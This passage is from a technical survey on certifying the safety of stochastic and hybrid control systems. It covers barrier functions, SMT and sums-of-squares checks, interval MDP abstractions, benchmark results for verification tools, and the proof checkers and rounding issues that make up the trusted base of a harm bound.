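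They can also use this loss to train the policy and the certificate together, so that the policy becomes easier to certify as it learns. One of their examples is a model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft, which must switch from near-hover to forward flight despite random disturbances.

They also reran the method of Neustroev and colleagues without the requirement to stay in the target. For each method, the table gives the largest model with a proved result:

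| Method | Model | State variables | Proved success probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of squares, discrete time (Mazouz and colleagues) | Temperature of three rooms | 3 | 0.79 | 100 minutes |
| Neural certificate with separate verifier (Neustroev and colleagues, rerun) | Inverted pendulum | 2 | 0.95 | 2 minutes |
| Training on bounds, fixed policy (Kong and colleagues) | Geometric Brownian motion | 5 | 0.95 | 32 hours |
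| Training on bounds, policy trained too (Kong and colleagues) | Tilt-rotor aircraft | 3 | 0.95 | 23 hours |

The older method ran out of memory on a model with three variables after creating 434,186 cells. Training on bounds needed 7,319 cells for the same model. But for geometric Brownian motion, training on bounds took 14 seconds with two variables, 11 minutes with three, 71 minutes with four and 32 hours with five. At this rate, a model with ten variables would take too long. A success probability of 0.95 also still allows a 5% chance of failure.

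For larger models, Kong and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee based on sampling. They train the whole network and then use linear programming to adjust its last layer so that the conditions hold at a million random states. This takes about a minute and a half for ten variables. With confidence $1-10^{-9}$, the conditions hold everywhere except in a region with at most 0.013% of the sampling probability.

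This does not bound the probability of harm, because the system may spend most of its time in the exceptional region. In ten dimensions, that region can also be wide despite its small volume. If the samples are uniform over a cube, a central cube 40% as wide contains only $0.4^{10}$, or about 0.0105%, of the volume. The conditions could fail throughout this central cube, where a good controller may keep the system almost all the time. The researchers acknowledge that the probability bound holds only if the conditions are also true in the exceptional region.

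### Solvers that look for a counterexample

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides whether a set of formulas has a solution. To verify a barrier function, the user asks the solver for a state outside the harm set where $\mathcal{L}V>c$. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the growth condition holds everywhere. If it finds one, the learner can use it as a counterexample.

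An algorithm can always decide whether polynomial inequalities over the real numbers hold everywhere, but the time it takes can grow extremely fast with the number of variables. The SMT solvers used to check these inequalities can also search for the certificate. In their work on quantitative supermartingale certificates, Abate and colleagues write both the certificate and the policy as polynomials with unknown coefficients and reduce finding the coefficients to an SMT problem.

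Functions such as sine and the exponential, which also appear in smooth neural networks, make the problem undecidable in general. A $\delta$-complete solver, such as dReal, gets around this by allowing a small one-sided error. It answers either "unsatisfiable", which means that the formulas have no solution, or "$\delta$-satisfiable", which means only that they have a solution if every inequality is loosened by $\delta$.

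Suppose the solver must find an $x$ with $0.54x^2-4x^4>0.01823$. None exists, because the maximum of the left side is 0.018225. With $\delta=0.001$, the solver may still return $x=0.26$, because the left side there exceeds $0.01823-\delta=0.01723$. Kong and colleagues note that such spurious counterexamples can prolong training. Choosing a smaller $\delta$, or training the certificate to satisfy its conditions with a margin larger than $\delta$, can prevent them.

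When the solver searches for a counterexample, the error cannot invalidate the proof, because the proof relies on the answer "unsatisfiable", which is exact. When the solver searches for the coefficients of a certificate, it returns "$\delta$-satisfiable" if it succeeds, and the certificate may slightly violate its conditions. The solver must then fix those coefficients and search for a counterexample to the resulting function.

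### Value functions from reinforcement learning

Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a value function alongside the policy. It predicts the sum of future rewards, where a reward $k$ steps away counts $\gamma^k$ times as much, for some $\gamma<1$. Let the only reward be 1 on entering the harm set, after which the run ends. The value of a state is then $V(x)=\mathbb{E}\,\gamma^{\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the number of steps until harm, and outside the harm set it satisfies

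$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(X_{k+1})\mid X_k=x\big]=V(x).$$

This is already a certificate. If a non-negative function $V$ is at least 1 on the harm set and satisfies this condition with $\le$ in place of $=$, then $\gamma^kV(X_k)$ is a supermartingale until harm occurs. If harm occurs by step $T$, $\gamma^kV(X_k)$ is at least $\gamma^T$ at that step. The probability of harm within $T$ steps is therefore at most $\gamma^{-T}V(x_0)$, which is about $2.7\,V(x_0)$ for $\gamma=0.99$ and $T=100$.

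A learned value function is only approximate, and small errors can make the harm bound much looser. If the error is at most $e$ in every state, adding the constant $e(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$ to the function always restores the inequality. For $\gamma=0.99$ this constant is $199e$, which adds about $544e$ to the harm bound over 100 steps, so an error of $e=0.001$ would add more than 0.5. Since $e$ isn't known in advance, a verifier still has to check the learned function, which will usually need further training before it passes.

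*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for requirements on infinite runs, such as visiting a target again and again. If a policy meets the requirement with probability 1, and the expected waiting times have an upper limit, then its value function for a suitable reward can be turned into a certificate. In this example, the reward is 1 in the target, and the certificate is $1/(1-\gamma)$ minus the value. Outside the target, the certificate falls on average as the next visit comes closer.

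The researchers tested the result in a maze of 20 by 20 cells where the agent sometimes slips sideways. For each of eight requirements, they compared a policy that meets it with probability 1 to one that does not. The certificates passed for every policy of the first kind and failed for every policy of the second, and PRISM confirmed the difference. This supports the theorem but is little evidence about learned value functions, because the researchers computed the values by solving linear equations. They leave continuous models to future work. The certificates can only prove that a policy meets a requirement with probability 1, which no policy can do for safety in a model where some risk of harm is unavoidable.

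### Functions proposed by a language model

A language model can also propose a formula for $V$ directly, including formulas that a search over polynomials can't find. For the quantity with the pull towards 0, it might produce the exponential barrier $e^{a(x^2-9)}$ with $a=1/0.18$. To prove that the growth rate is largest at $x=0$, it can substitute $y=ax^2$, which makes the rate proportional to $(\tfrac12-y)e^y$. The derivative is $-(\tfrac12+y)e^y$, which is negative for $y\ge0$. A proof assistant can check this argument regardless of where the formula came from.

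Once the language model has suggested the exponential form, an ordinary optimiser can find the value of $a$ that gives the lowest bound.

The checker must test every condition of the barrier theorem, including smoothness, because a language model could propose a function with a kink, such as $|x|/3$.

GPT-5's success in the trial by Kabra and colleagues is encouraging, but the models in that trial contained no probabilities. A similar trial for stochastic models would have to show that the proposed barrier functions pass an exact check of the generator, including in models with more than five variables.

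## Hybrid models: jumps, resets and reduction to finite models

A barrier function for an SDE relies on a state that changes continuously. But equipment also switches, fails and hits things, which can make the state jump, and a single jump can sharply change the chance of harm. Jumps can be handled either by adding conditions for them to the barrier function or by replacing the whole model with a finite one.

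### The parts of a stochastic hybrid system

A heater with a thermostat has all the parts of a stochastic hybrid system. Temperatures are in °C and times in hours.

- It has three modes: off, on and broken.
- Each mode has its own SDE. The room follows $dx=-1\,dt+\sigma\,dW$ while the heater is off or broken, and $dx=2\,dt+\sigma\,dW$ while it is on.
- Spontaneous jumps occur at a rate that may depend on the state. While the heater is on, it breaks at a rate of $10^{-5}$ per hour.
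- Forced jumps occur when the state reaches a boundary, called a guard. The thermostat switches the heater off at 21 °C and on at 19 °C.
- A reset draws the state after a jump from a probability distribution. When the thermostat calls for heat, the burner lights with probability 0.9999 and otherwise breaks. A reset can also change continuous quantities, such as the speed of a ball when it bounces.

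*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which covers the stochastic part of a yearly competition between verification tools, describes a larger example. Two self-driving cars steer into the same gap between lanes. Each car has five continuous variables, and random disturbances affect its position. One car notices the other after a random reaction time, then continues or turns back depending on the predicted time to a collision.

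### What each kind of jump adds to the barrier conditions

Let $V(q,x)$ be a barrier function with its own formula in each mode $q$, and let $r(q,x)$ be the rate of spontaneous jumps. The generator gains a term:

$$\mathcal{L}V=\nabla V\cdot f_q+\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}\!\big(\sigma_q\sigma_q^{\mathsf T}\nabla^2V\big)+r(q,x)\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[V(q',x')\big]-V(q,x)\Big),$$

where $(q',x')$ is the state after the jump. In a short time $dt$, a jump occurs with probability $r\,dt$ and changes $V$ by the amount in the large brackets on average. The growth condition is still $\mathcal{L}V\le c$.

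A forced jump adds a separate inequality at every point of the guard that the system can reach:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(q',x')\big]\le V(q,x).$$

This inequality has no allowance $c$ because the jump takes no time. If both conditions hold and only finitely many jumps occur by time $T$, the harm probability is again at most $V(q_0,x_0)+cT$, because Dynkin's formula bounds the expected growth of $V$ between forced jumps and the jumps do not increase $V$ on average.

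For the heater, count the broken mode as harm, so $V=1$ there, and set the noise to zero to keep the numbers simple. The room then cools for two hours and warms for one, over and over. A suitable barrier function is linear in the temperature within each of the other modes:

| Mode | $V$ at 19 °C | $V$ at 21 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Off | $10\times10^{-5}$ | $2.67\times10^{-5}$ |
| On | 0 | $2.67\times10^{-5}$ |

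While the heater is off, $V$ rises by $3.67\times10^{-5}$ per hour. While it is on, $V$ rises by $2.67\times10^{-5}$ per hour and the jump term adds at most $10^{-5}$, so $c=3.67\times10^{-5}$ is enough. At 19 °C, $V$ is $10^{-4}$ before the jump and averages $10^{-4}\times1+0.9999\times0=10^{-4}$ after it. The jump at 21 °C leaves $V$ unchanged. Starting at 21 °C with the heater off, the chance of a breakdown within 1,000 hours is therefore at most 0.0367. The true value is about 0.036.

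A checker that omitted the forced jumps would accept a false bound. With $V=0$ in both working modes, the growth condition holds for $c=10^{-5}$, which would give a bound of 0.01 on the chance of a breakdown.

### Why forced jumps with random outcomes are harder

If spontaneous jumps raise $V$ in some state, the drift in that state can compensate, because both appear in the same inequality. Nothing can compensate for an increase at a forced jump, so $V$ must already be high enough when the system reaches the guard, as it is for the heater at 19 °C. The certificate's values along the smooth motion before the jump therefore have to account for it.

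The proof also requires that only finitely many jumps occur in any finite time. A model without this property is called Zeno. For example, if a ball's first bounce lasts one second and each later bounce lasts half as long as the one before, infinitely many bounces fit into two seconds, and the model does not define what happens afterwards. A thermostat that switches on and off at exactly 20 °C would have a similar fault, because a noisy temperature that reaches 20 °C crosses it infinitely many times in the next instant, however short.

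Xia and Cosner (2026), in *Reach-Avoid Certificates for Contact-based Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, prove that a class of systems with forced jumps is not Zeno. Suppose that every reset puts the state at least a distance $\delta$ from the guard, and that the distance to the guard has a drift of at most $A$ and a noise strength of at most $s$. Then the time to the next jump is at least $\delta/(2A)$ with probability at least

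$$1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{\delta A}{4s^2}\right).$$

The same argument works for the thermostat. With $\delta=2$, $A=2$ and $s=0.5$, each phase lasts at least half an hour with probability at least 98%. Infinitely many jumps would almost surely include infinitely many phases this long, which would take infinite time. A second version of the result covers bounces, where the state starts on the guard but moves away from it fast enough.

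### A certificate for systems that act through contact

In Xia and Cosner's systems, the controller acts only at forced jumps, as when a foot kicks a ball. Its action determines the probability distribution of the state after the jump. They say earlier certificates covered jumps that arrive at random, follow a timer or occur when the controller chooses, but not forced jumps with random outcomes.

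The reach-avoid certificate $V$, scaled to be at most 1 on the starting states and at least $\lambda$ on the harm set, can be extended to systems with contacts. As before, $V$ must fall on average at some minimum rate during smooth motion. It must now also not rise on average at a contact. If these conditions hold, the system reaches its target before any harm with probability at least $1-1/\lambda$, with no time limit.

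The certificate was tested on three models. In the first, a probe drifts through a field of debris. If it leaves the field on the left, a recovery system puts it back at a random place, but with probability 0.1 drops it onto the debris. The probe has only two variables, so its success probability could also be computed numerically on a fine grid. The certificate proves a success probability of at least 80% on 93.6% of the area where the probability is actually that high. An ideal function with the same required rate of decrease would cover 99.2%, so most of the shortfall comes from the limited form of the function used.

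The second model is a hopping robot that lands with too much energy and has to lose it over about 13 hops. Its damper fails on 0.3% of landings. A degree-8 polynomial proves that the robot succeeds with probability at least 0.90, and a program confirmed the proof in exact rational arithmetic on 380 boxes. The program had rejected an earlier polynomial because it violated a condition between the grid points used to find it. The robot never failed in 6,000 simulated runs, though two runs ended before it had finished.

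In the third, a ball has to travel 16 metres past three obstacles. A policy that ignores the obstacles collided with them in 68 of 200 runs. When the researchers used the certificate to replace unsuitable kicks, all 200 runs reached the target without a collision. The certified success probability is 0.95, but the proof is weaker than for the robot. The condition at contacts relies on numerical integration over a grid, with a correction for the gaps between grid points. The theorem also assumes that the function has a second derivative everywhere, but it has none on some surfaces. Its slope is continuous there, unlike the slope of $|x|$ at zero, so a more general version of Itô's formula would probably repair the argument.

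None of the three models has more than four continuous variables, and all the proofs allow at least a 5% chance of failure. The theorem does not cover spontaneous jumps, which the thermostat example needs. Adding the rate term to the condition on smooth motion looks straightforward.

### From cells to an MDP with intervals

The other route, called abstraction, divides the continuous states into cells and treats each cell as one state of a finite model. Take the heated room from earlier sections, with the heater fixed at 0.56. The next temperature is then

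$$x_{k+1}=20+0.32\,(x_k-20)+0.6\,w_k .$$

We can divide the permitted range from 17 °C to 23 °C into 60 cells of 0.1 °C and add one state for harm. The chance of moving from a cell to harm depends on where in the cell the temperature starts. From the cell between 20 °C and 20.1 °C, it ranges from $5.73\times10^{-7}$ to $5.94\times10^{-7}$. Computing such a range for every pair of cells gives an interval MDP. In a hybrid model, each mode gets its own cells, and the calculation includes the jumps.

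The solver then assumes the worst probabilities the intervals allow. Suppose a cell leads to harm with a probability between 0.001 and 0.003, to cell B with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4, and to cell C with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8. The probability of harm is 0.05 from B and 0.01 from C. The solver gives every outcome its minimum, then assigns the remaining 0.199 to the most dangerous outcomes first. Harm gets 0.003, B gets 0.397 and C gets 0.6, so the upper bound is about 0.029. Assigning the remainder to the safest outcomes first gives a lower bound of about 0.019. The difference between the two bounds shows how much precision is lost by dividing the model into cells.

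These bounds can be much too wide. A room that starts near the cold edge of its cell is more likely to end up too cold and less likely to end up too hot. No starting point makes both outcomes more likely, but separate intervals allow both probabilities to be high at once. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) reduces this problem by also bounding the probability of reaching a group of cells. If the next state is almost certain to land in one of two neighbouring cells but could land in either, the lower bound for each cell may be close to 0 while the lower bound for the pair is close to 1.

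Intervals can also represent random delays, such as repair times that do not follow an exponential distribution. *Effective Stochastic Automata Model Checking by Interval Abstraction (extended version)* (2026) draws an interval at random for each delay and uses the worst-case delay within it. The result is an upper bound on the largest probability of harm.

If the noise distribution is unknown, the intervals can be estimated from measurements. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) does this for linear systems. The intervals and the harm bound then hold only with a certain confidence.

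### Adding the discretization error

A simpler abstraction uses the centre of each cell to represent the whole cell. This produces an ordinary MDP, whose harm probability needs a correction. Suppose that moving the starting point from the centre to anywhere else in the cell changes the probability of any event in the next step by at most $\kappa$. Each step then adds an error of at most $\kappa$. Errors from the remaining steps carry over as an average, so they do not grow, and

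$$\text{harm probability within } T \text{ steps}\;\le\;\text{MDP result}+\kappa T .$$

For the heated room with cells of width $h$, half a cell changes the expected next temperature by $0.16\,h$. For a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.6, this gives

$$\kappa\le\frac{0.16\,h}{0.6\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx0.106\,h .$$

With cells of 0.1 °C, the correction over 100 steps is more than 1, so the bound is useless. The true chance of harm is about $2\times10^{-4}$. Reducing the correction to $10^{-4}$ takes about 640,000 cells, even for a model with a single variable. The intervals work much better for small probabilities. In the cell just above 20 °C, they overstate the chance of harm in the next step by less than 4%.

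### How the grid grows

With 100 cells per dimension, a model with three variables has $10^6$ cells and one with six has $10^{12}$. Storing one 8-byte number per cell takes 8 megabytes in three dimensions and 8 terabytes in six. Checking $10^{12}$ states would take almost a year at the speed of the verified checker for finite models. Halving the cell width in six dimensions multiplies the number of cells by 64.

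The number of transitions grows even faster. If the noise can move the state to any of 10 cells along each axis, each cell has 1,000 possible successors in three dimensions and a million in six. The six-dimensional model then has $10^{18}$ intervals, which would take about 16 million terabytes to store.

Some of this storage is avoidable. *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions* (2024) points out that the standard construction ignores structure such as independent noise in each dimension. If the tool stores the intervals for each axis separately, it can store 60 intervals per cell instead of a million, but the number of cells stays the same.

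### What current tools achieve

The competition report by Abate and colleagues gives results for several tools. IntervalMDP.jl and IMPaCT build interval MDPs, AMYTISS builds ordinary MDPs, SySCoRe simplifies the model before dividing it into cells, and PRoTECT searches for polynomial barrier functions. In this table, success means reaching a target or staying safe, depending on the model.

| Tool | Model | Variables | Cells | Success probability | Gap to upper bound | Time |
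|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntervalMDP.jl | Patrol robot | 2 | 1,681 | 0.9998 on average | 0.0002 | 20 seconds |
| IntervalMDP.jl | Anaesthesia | 3 | 4,800 | 0.34 on average | 0.66 | 1 second |
| IntervalMDP.jl | Building | 7 | 4.9 million | below $10^{-10}$ | above 0.9999 | 2.2 hours |
| IntervalMDP.jl | Vehicle | 7 | 157,500 | 0 | not given | 31 hours |
| IMPaCT | Vehicle, simplified | 3 | 7,938 | not given | not given | 52 minutes |
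| AMYTISS | Vehicle, simplified | 3 | not given | about 0.99 | not given | 6 minutes |
| SySCoRe | Building | 7, reduced to 2 | 9 million | 0.973 at best | not given | 71 seconds |
| PRoTECT | Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | none | 0.80 | not given | 15 seconds |

The two largest runs with IntervalMDP.jl proved almost nothing. For the seven-variable vehicle, the cells were so large that none fitted entirely inside the target, so the tool could not guarantee success from any starting state.

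SySCoRe did much better on the building because only one zone's temperature matters, and two variables predict it well enough. Its bound includes the error from leaving out the other five variables. However, the tools may not have analysed the same building, since their versions of the equations differ, according to the report.

Graphics processors suit this work because they can calculate many cells at once. *IntervalMDP.jl* (2024) reports that its version for ordinary processors was two to four times as fast as earlier tools, and its graphics version was faster by orders of magnitude on the larger models. AMYTISS analysed the simplified vehicle on a machine with a graphics processor. Its result of 0.99 has no error bound, so it is an estimate, not a proof. AMYTISS can also save memory by recomputing transition probabilities as needed instead of storing them, but this takes longer. Faster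 hardware helps with three or four variables, but a thousandfold speedup offsets the added computation of only one and a half more dimensions at 100 cells each.

The report contains only simulation estimates for the two cars changing lanes. Ordinary simulation found no collisions in the safest setting. A method that concentrates on the runs closest to a collision estimated the collision probability at $5.4\times10^{-7}$.

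### Barrier functions compared with cells

A barrier function of an unsuitable form gives a loose bound in models with jumps too. PRoTECT proves that a heated room with Brownian noise and random jumps stays safe with probability at least 0.999, although by the room's equations the edge of the harm set is more than nine standard deviations from the usual temperature. The proof took a tenth of a second. Interval MDPs are more predictable, since smaller cells usually tighten the bound and the gap between the lower and upper bounds shows how much it could still improve, but they become impractical beyond a few dimensions. Barrier functions avoid a grid if the model is polynomial, and otherwise the verifier can still use large boxes wherever the inequalities hold easily.

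The routes are closely related, and *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (2023) treats them in a single framework. The upper bounds from an interval MDP form a barrier function that is constant within each cell and changes with the number of steps left.

A polynomial barrier function is a short piece of evidence, and a reader can compare its conditions with the intended claim, which can reveal errors. For example, the competition report gives a safety probability of 0.999 for a building model with four variables, but the starting temperatures it lists lie outside the model's temperature range. Either the report contains a misprint or the proof is about the wrong starting states.

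Analysing an interval MDP produces a number for every cell, but a checker must also confirm that every interval contains the true transition probabilities. The intervals are easy to get wrong. IMPaCT computes their endpoints with general optimisation software, and if the search misses the true maximum, the interval is too narrow and the harm bound may be false.

When two tools disagree, it can be impossible to tell which is right without a certificate. For the probability of a rare event in a model of a sewage plant, ProbReach gave an upper bound of $9.15\times10^{-7}$, while hpnmg calculated $9.73\times10^{-7}$ with an estimated error of about $10^{-12}$. These results contradict each other unless the tools analysed different versions of the model, and the simulation results in the same comparison are too imprecise to show which is right.

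## What a checker must contain and what remains trusted

When the model is hybrid and the policy is a neural network, the evidence that would settle a disagreement between two tools has several parts, which different programs produce and check.

### The evidence for one harm bound

This example uses the heated room in discrete time again, but now a small neural network chooses the heater setting, and the heater breaks with probability $10^{-7}$ per step. The model therefore has two modes, working and broken. Harm means that the heater is broken or that the temperature is below 17 °C or above 23 °C. The claim is that, from every permitted start, the probability of harm within 100 steps is at most $10^{-4}$.

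The setting $u^*(x)=(20.4-0.6x)/(25-0.5x)$ makes the expected next temperature exactly 20 °C. If the network's output is always within 0.005 of $u^*$, the expected next temperature is within 0.0825 °C of 20 °C, and the chance of leaving the range in one step is at most $7.5\times10^{-7}$. Including the risk of a breakdown, the chance of harm in one step is at most $8.5\times10^{-7}$. The function $V$ that is 0 in every permitted state and 1 on the harm set therefore satisfies the barrier theorem with $c=8.5\times10^{-7}$, and the harm bound is $8.5\times10^{-5}$.

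The complete evidence for this claim has seven items:

| Item | Who produces it | What checks it | Verified checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model and its formal meaning | engineers, perhaps from an AI draft | people compare it with the equipment | impossible for this comparison |
| Exact weights of the policy | the training program | a comparison of two files | hardly needed |
| Harm set, horizon and limit | the people responsible for safety | people read them | impossible for their meaning |
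| $V$ and $c$ | any search program or AI system | nothing, beyond the inequalities | not needed |
| Proofs of the inequalities | a solver or AI prover | exact or safely rounded arithmetic | yes for finite MDPs; proof assistants can check polynomials |
| Bounds on the network's outputs | a neural network verifier | a separate proof checker | yes, for small networks |
| Soundness theorem, here the barrier theorem | mathematicians or AI provers, once | a proof assistant | its kernel; the continuous-time theorem still lacks some formal theory |

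No published harm bound for a hybrid model with a neural policy seems to have verified checkers for all of its mathematical items.

### Proofs from logic solvers

SAT solvers have produced checkable proofs for years. A SAT solver decides whether a set of conditions on yes-or-no variables can all be true at once. For example, the four conditions "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or b" and "not a or not b" cannot all be true.

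A proof of this takes two lines. The first line adds the clause "a", because if a were false, the first clause would require b to be true and the second would require it to be false. The second line derives a contradiction, because with a true, the third clause requires b to be true and the fourth requires it to be false. In the LRAT format, each line also lists the earlier clauses it needs, so the checker never has to search for them and stays simple enough to prove correct.

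SMT solvers add arithmetic to this logic. In Alethe, a standard format for their proofs, a proof is a list of assumptions and steps. Each step names a rule and the earlier lines it uses, and the last step derives a contradiction. In LFSC, another format, the proof rules are part of the input, so one checker can serve different solvers, but someone has to make sure that each set of rules is correct.

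### Proofs about a network's outputs

Many networks consist of ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once we know which case applies to each neuron, the network is linear. A proof can therefore split into cases and refute each one by adding up linear equations and inequalities.

Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *PICID*, give an example with three inputs between 0 and 1 and the output

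$$o=\mathrm{ReLU}(2i_2+i_3)-\mathrm{ReLU}(i_1-i_2).$$

To prove that $o$ is always above −2, suppose that $o\le-2$. If the second ReLU is zero, the output cannot be negative, which is a contradiction. Otherwise the network's equations add up to

$$i_1-3i_2-i_3-a+o=0,$$

where $a\ge0$ is the amount by which the first ReLU exceeds its input. But the left side is at most $1-2=-1$. The certificate for this case is just the list of multipliers for the equations, and the checker does the addition.

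A network with 300 neurons has up to $2^{300}$ cases. The verifier PICID rules out most of them in bulk by combining the older verifier Marabou with a SAT solver. It writes a single proof in Alethe, and Carcara, an independent program, checks it in exact arithmetic. These are the results without parallel search:

| Benchmark | Neurons | Claims proved | Average time to prove | Average time to check | Outcome |
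|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 300 | 95 | 631 s | 503 s | 94 valid, 1 with gaps |
| Cersyve | 64–198 | 8 | 128 s | 45 s | 5 valid, 1 with gaps, 2 invalid |
| SafeNLP (text) | 128 | 246 | 165 s | 67 s | 200 valid, 46 without a proof |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 512–1,024 | 209 | 367 s | 18 s | 201 valid, 8 without a proof |

A gap is a step that PICID marks as unproved because its floating-point calculation was unstable. In the Cersyve proof with gaps, the claim was false, and the gaps showed which cases might make it false. Carcara rejected two other Cersyve proofs. No complete, accepted proof is known to contain an error.

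The 54 claims without a proof lack one because the program settled them during preprocessing, which doesn't produce proofs. Preprocessing also turns the network into equations for all the other claims. Carcara's verdict is therefore about these equations, and users have to trust that the equations match the network.

Checking an ACAS Xu proof takes almost as long as finding it, whereas a certificate for a finite model needs only one pass over the transitions. NeuralSAT, the faster verifier, proved 135 ACAS Xu claims but produced proofs for only 80, and 22 of those were too large to check within the limits. On the problems every method solved, NeuralSAT took 49 seconds to prove a claim and 731 seconds to check the proof, while PICID took 226 seconds to prove a claim and 114 seconds to check the proof.

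Two papers that share authors with *PICID* describe drawbacks of producing proofs. According to *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), the proofs tend to be extremely large, and removing unnecessary lemmas adds 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that verifiers also have to switch off some optimisations that their proof formats do not support. It proposes a way to produce proofs for one of these optimisations, abstraction, which replaces the network with a simpler one.

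Carcara has no correctness proof, but Isabelle can rebuild an Alethe proof and check it with its own kernel. Marabou's built-in checker is weaker than Carcara because it is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2025) rewrote that checker in Imandra, a programming language with a theorem prover, and proved it correct. Isac and colleagues know of no other verified checker for such proofs, but say that this one does not support basic optimisations and so only suits small networks.

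*Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) takes the different approach of proving once that a verifier's rules are correct for every possible network. Individual claims then need no proof, but users still have to trust the program that applies the rules.

For the heated room, the verifier must show that the network stays within 0.005 of $u^*$. PICID accepts only linear properties, but $u^*$ is within 0.0003 of a straight line on each 1 °C interval. Checking an upper and a lower linear limit on each of the six intervals takes twelve small queries. None of them involves probability, because the noise enters after the network produces its output. Tools for verifying probabilistic claims about the network itself are less mature. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) warns that newer solvers with probabilistic guarantees still lack proof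 certificates.

The verified parts also come from different systems: the MDP checker from Isabelle, the network checker from Imandra, and much of the recent theory of random processes from Lean. Anyone who combines them has to restate theorems from one system in another, and a mistake in restating them could invalidate the harm bound.

### Exact checking of sums of squares

For a polynomial barrier function, the evidence is an identity. The growth condition for $V=(x/3)^4$ in the previous example with a pull towards 0, with $c=0.00023$ and the rounded value $a=0.271$, becomes

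$$81\,(c-\mathcal{L}V)=4\,(x^2-0.06775)^2+0.002\,x^2+0.00026975 .$$

The checker expands the right side, compares the coefficients with those on the left and confirms that the numbers 4, 0.002 and 0.00026975 are not negative. A proof assistant can do this with its ordinary algebra tools.

In general, the checker must confirm that a matrix with $N$ rows is positive semidefinite, which takes about $N^3/6$ multiplications. At degree 24, this is about 16 million for three variables and a trillion for six. Exact checking is therefore practical for problems that solvers can handle today, but both the search and the check would need much more computation for larger ones.

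### Floating point, directed rounding and exact fractions

A checker runs fastest with plain floating-point arithmetic, but it can then accept a false inequality. Suppose $V$ is 0.5 in some state and its expected value after one step is $0.5+5\times10^{-17}$. Both numbers have the same 64-bit floating-point representation, so a test for zero growth passes. For a system that acts ten times a second, this growth can add up to $1.6\times10^{-8}$ in a year, which is 16 times a limit of one in a billion.

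Directed rounding avoids this error. The checker rounds the expected value up, to about $0.5+1.1\times10^{-16}$, and correctly rejects the claim. Each operation is still a fast hardware instruction, although the checker often needs both a lower and an upper result. However, it can reject a true inequality that holds by a very small margin. The verified interval iteration by Kohlen and colleagues shows that a proof assistant can be used to verify code of this kind.

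Exact fractions avoid both mistakes, but they can be slow because multiplying two fractions can double the number of digits. This is one reason Storm's policy iteration with fractions solved fewer benchmark problems than its interval iteration in floating point.

Fractions also cannot represent every number in a harm bound. In the heated room, the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$ is at most

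$$\frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{z\sqrt{2\pi}},$$

and the bound of $7.5\times10^{-7}$ comes from adding this expression for $z=4.8625$ and $z=5.1375$. The checker needs a fraction that is provably above each value, for example from the first terms of a series with a limit on the rest.

A sensible approach is to search in floating point, leave slack in every inequality, and use exact fractions or directed rounding for the final check.

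### From the model description to the state graph

A certificate for a finite model refers to a list of states and transitions, which a tool has to build from the engineer's description. The verified MDP checker does not cover this step. The Unified Markov Binary format (UMB) makes the resulting list easier to examine, but does not prove that the tool built it correctly.

In a UMB file, each state has choices, which correspond to actions, and each choice has branches that lead to the next states. State labels can mark the harm set. Each branch has a probability, stored as a floating-point number, a fraction or an interval. Fractions are important for an exact checker. If three branches each have probability 1/3 and the file stores these probabilities as 64-bit floating-point numbers, they add up to about $5.6\times10^{-17}$ less than 1, and a checker that requires a total of exactly 1 would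 reject the model.

The file can also record what each state means, such as the values of the model's variables, so an engineer could build the same model with PRISM and Storm and compare the two files state by state. The comparison would reveal a bug that made one of the tools drop an action, but not an error in the model's description. Andriushchenko and colleagues test the latest versions of the tools every night. These tests mainly confirm that files pass between tools without errors, but some also check the files' meaning.

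Combining tools can also add to the trusted base. In one example, Storm built a model of an attack on Bitcoin and merged equivalent states, reducing them from 11,475 to 7,551. mcsta then finished the analysis in 13 seconds, while Storm alone had no result after two minutes. A certificate for this result would apply to the smaller model, so users would also have to trust Storm's merging step.

UMB does not yet store policies, properties or symbolic conditions such as limits on a clock. It can store an interval MDP that approximates a hybrid model, but not the hybrid model itself. The network, the horizon and the threshold $\varepsilon$ must be in separate files, and the evidence must show that these files belong together.

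### Compilers and hardware

Even if a checker is proved correct, a bug in the compiler that turns it into machine code could make it accept a false certificate. Lean's kernel can run the check itself, which is slow but adds nothing to the trusted base. Compiled code is much faster, but the resulting theorem then also depends on the compiler. A verified compiler, such as CompCert for C, reduces this risk because it comes with a proof that the machine code behaves like the source program.

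No proof rules out a memory fault during the check. Running two independently written checkers on different machines makes it unlikely that the same fault or bug affects both. Still, when the bound $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion, an undetected error in the trusted base is probably more likely than the harm it bounds.

### The certified network and the deployed network

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes how a deployed network can differ from the one in the proof. Verifiers usually read an exported copy of the network, and the export can lose parts of its control flow. The two versions may also follow different conventions for padding or the order of the data, in which case a valid certificate applies to a different computation from the one deployed.

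Most proofs treat the weights and outputs as real numbers, but the running network also rounds them. Suppose a verifier proves that the room's network, in exact arithmetic, is within 0.0045 of $u^*$. This leaves 0.0005 for rounding errors. With 32-bit numbers, a small network's rounding error will usually be far below that, though the evidence must include a proved limit on this error. With bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI hardware, rounding the output alone can change it by almost 0.002, so the proof no longer applies.

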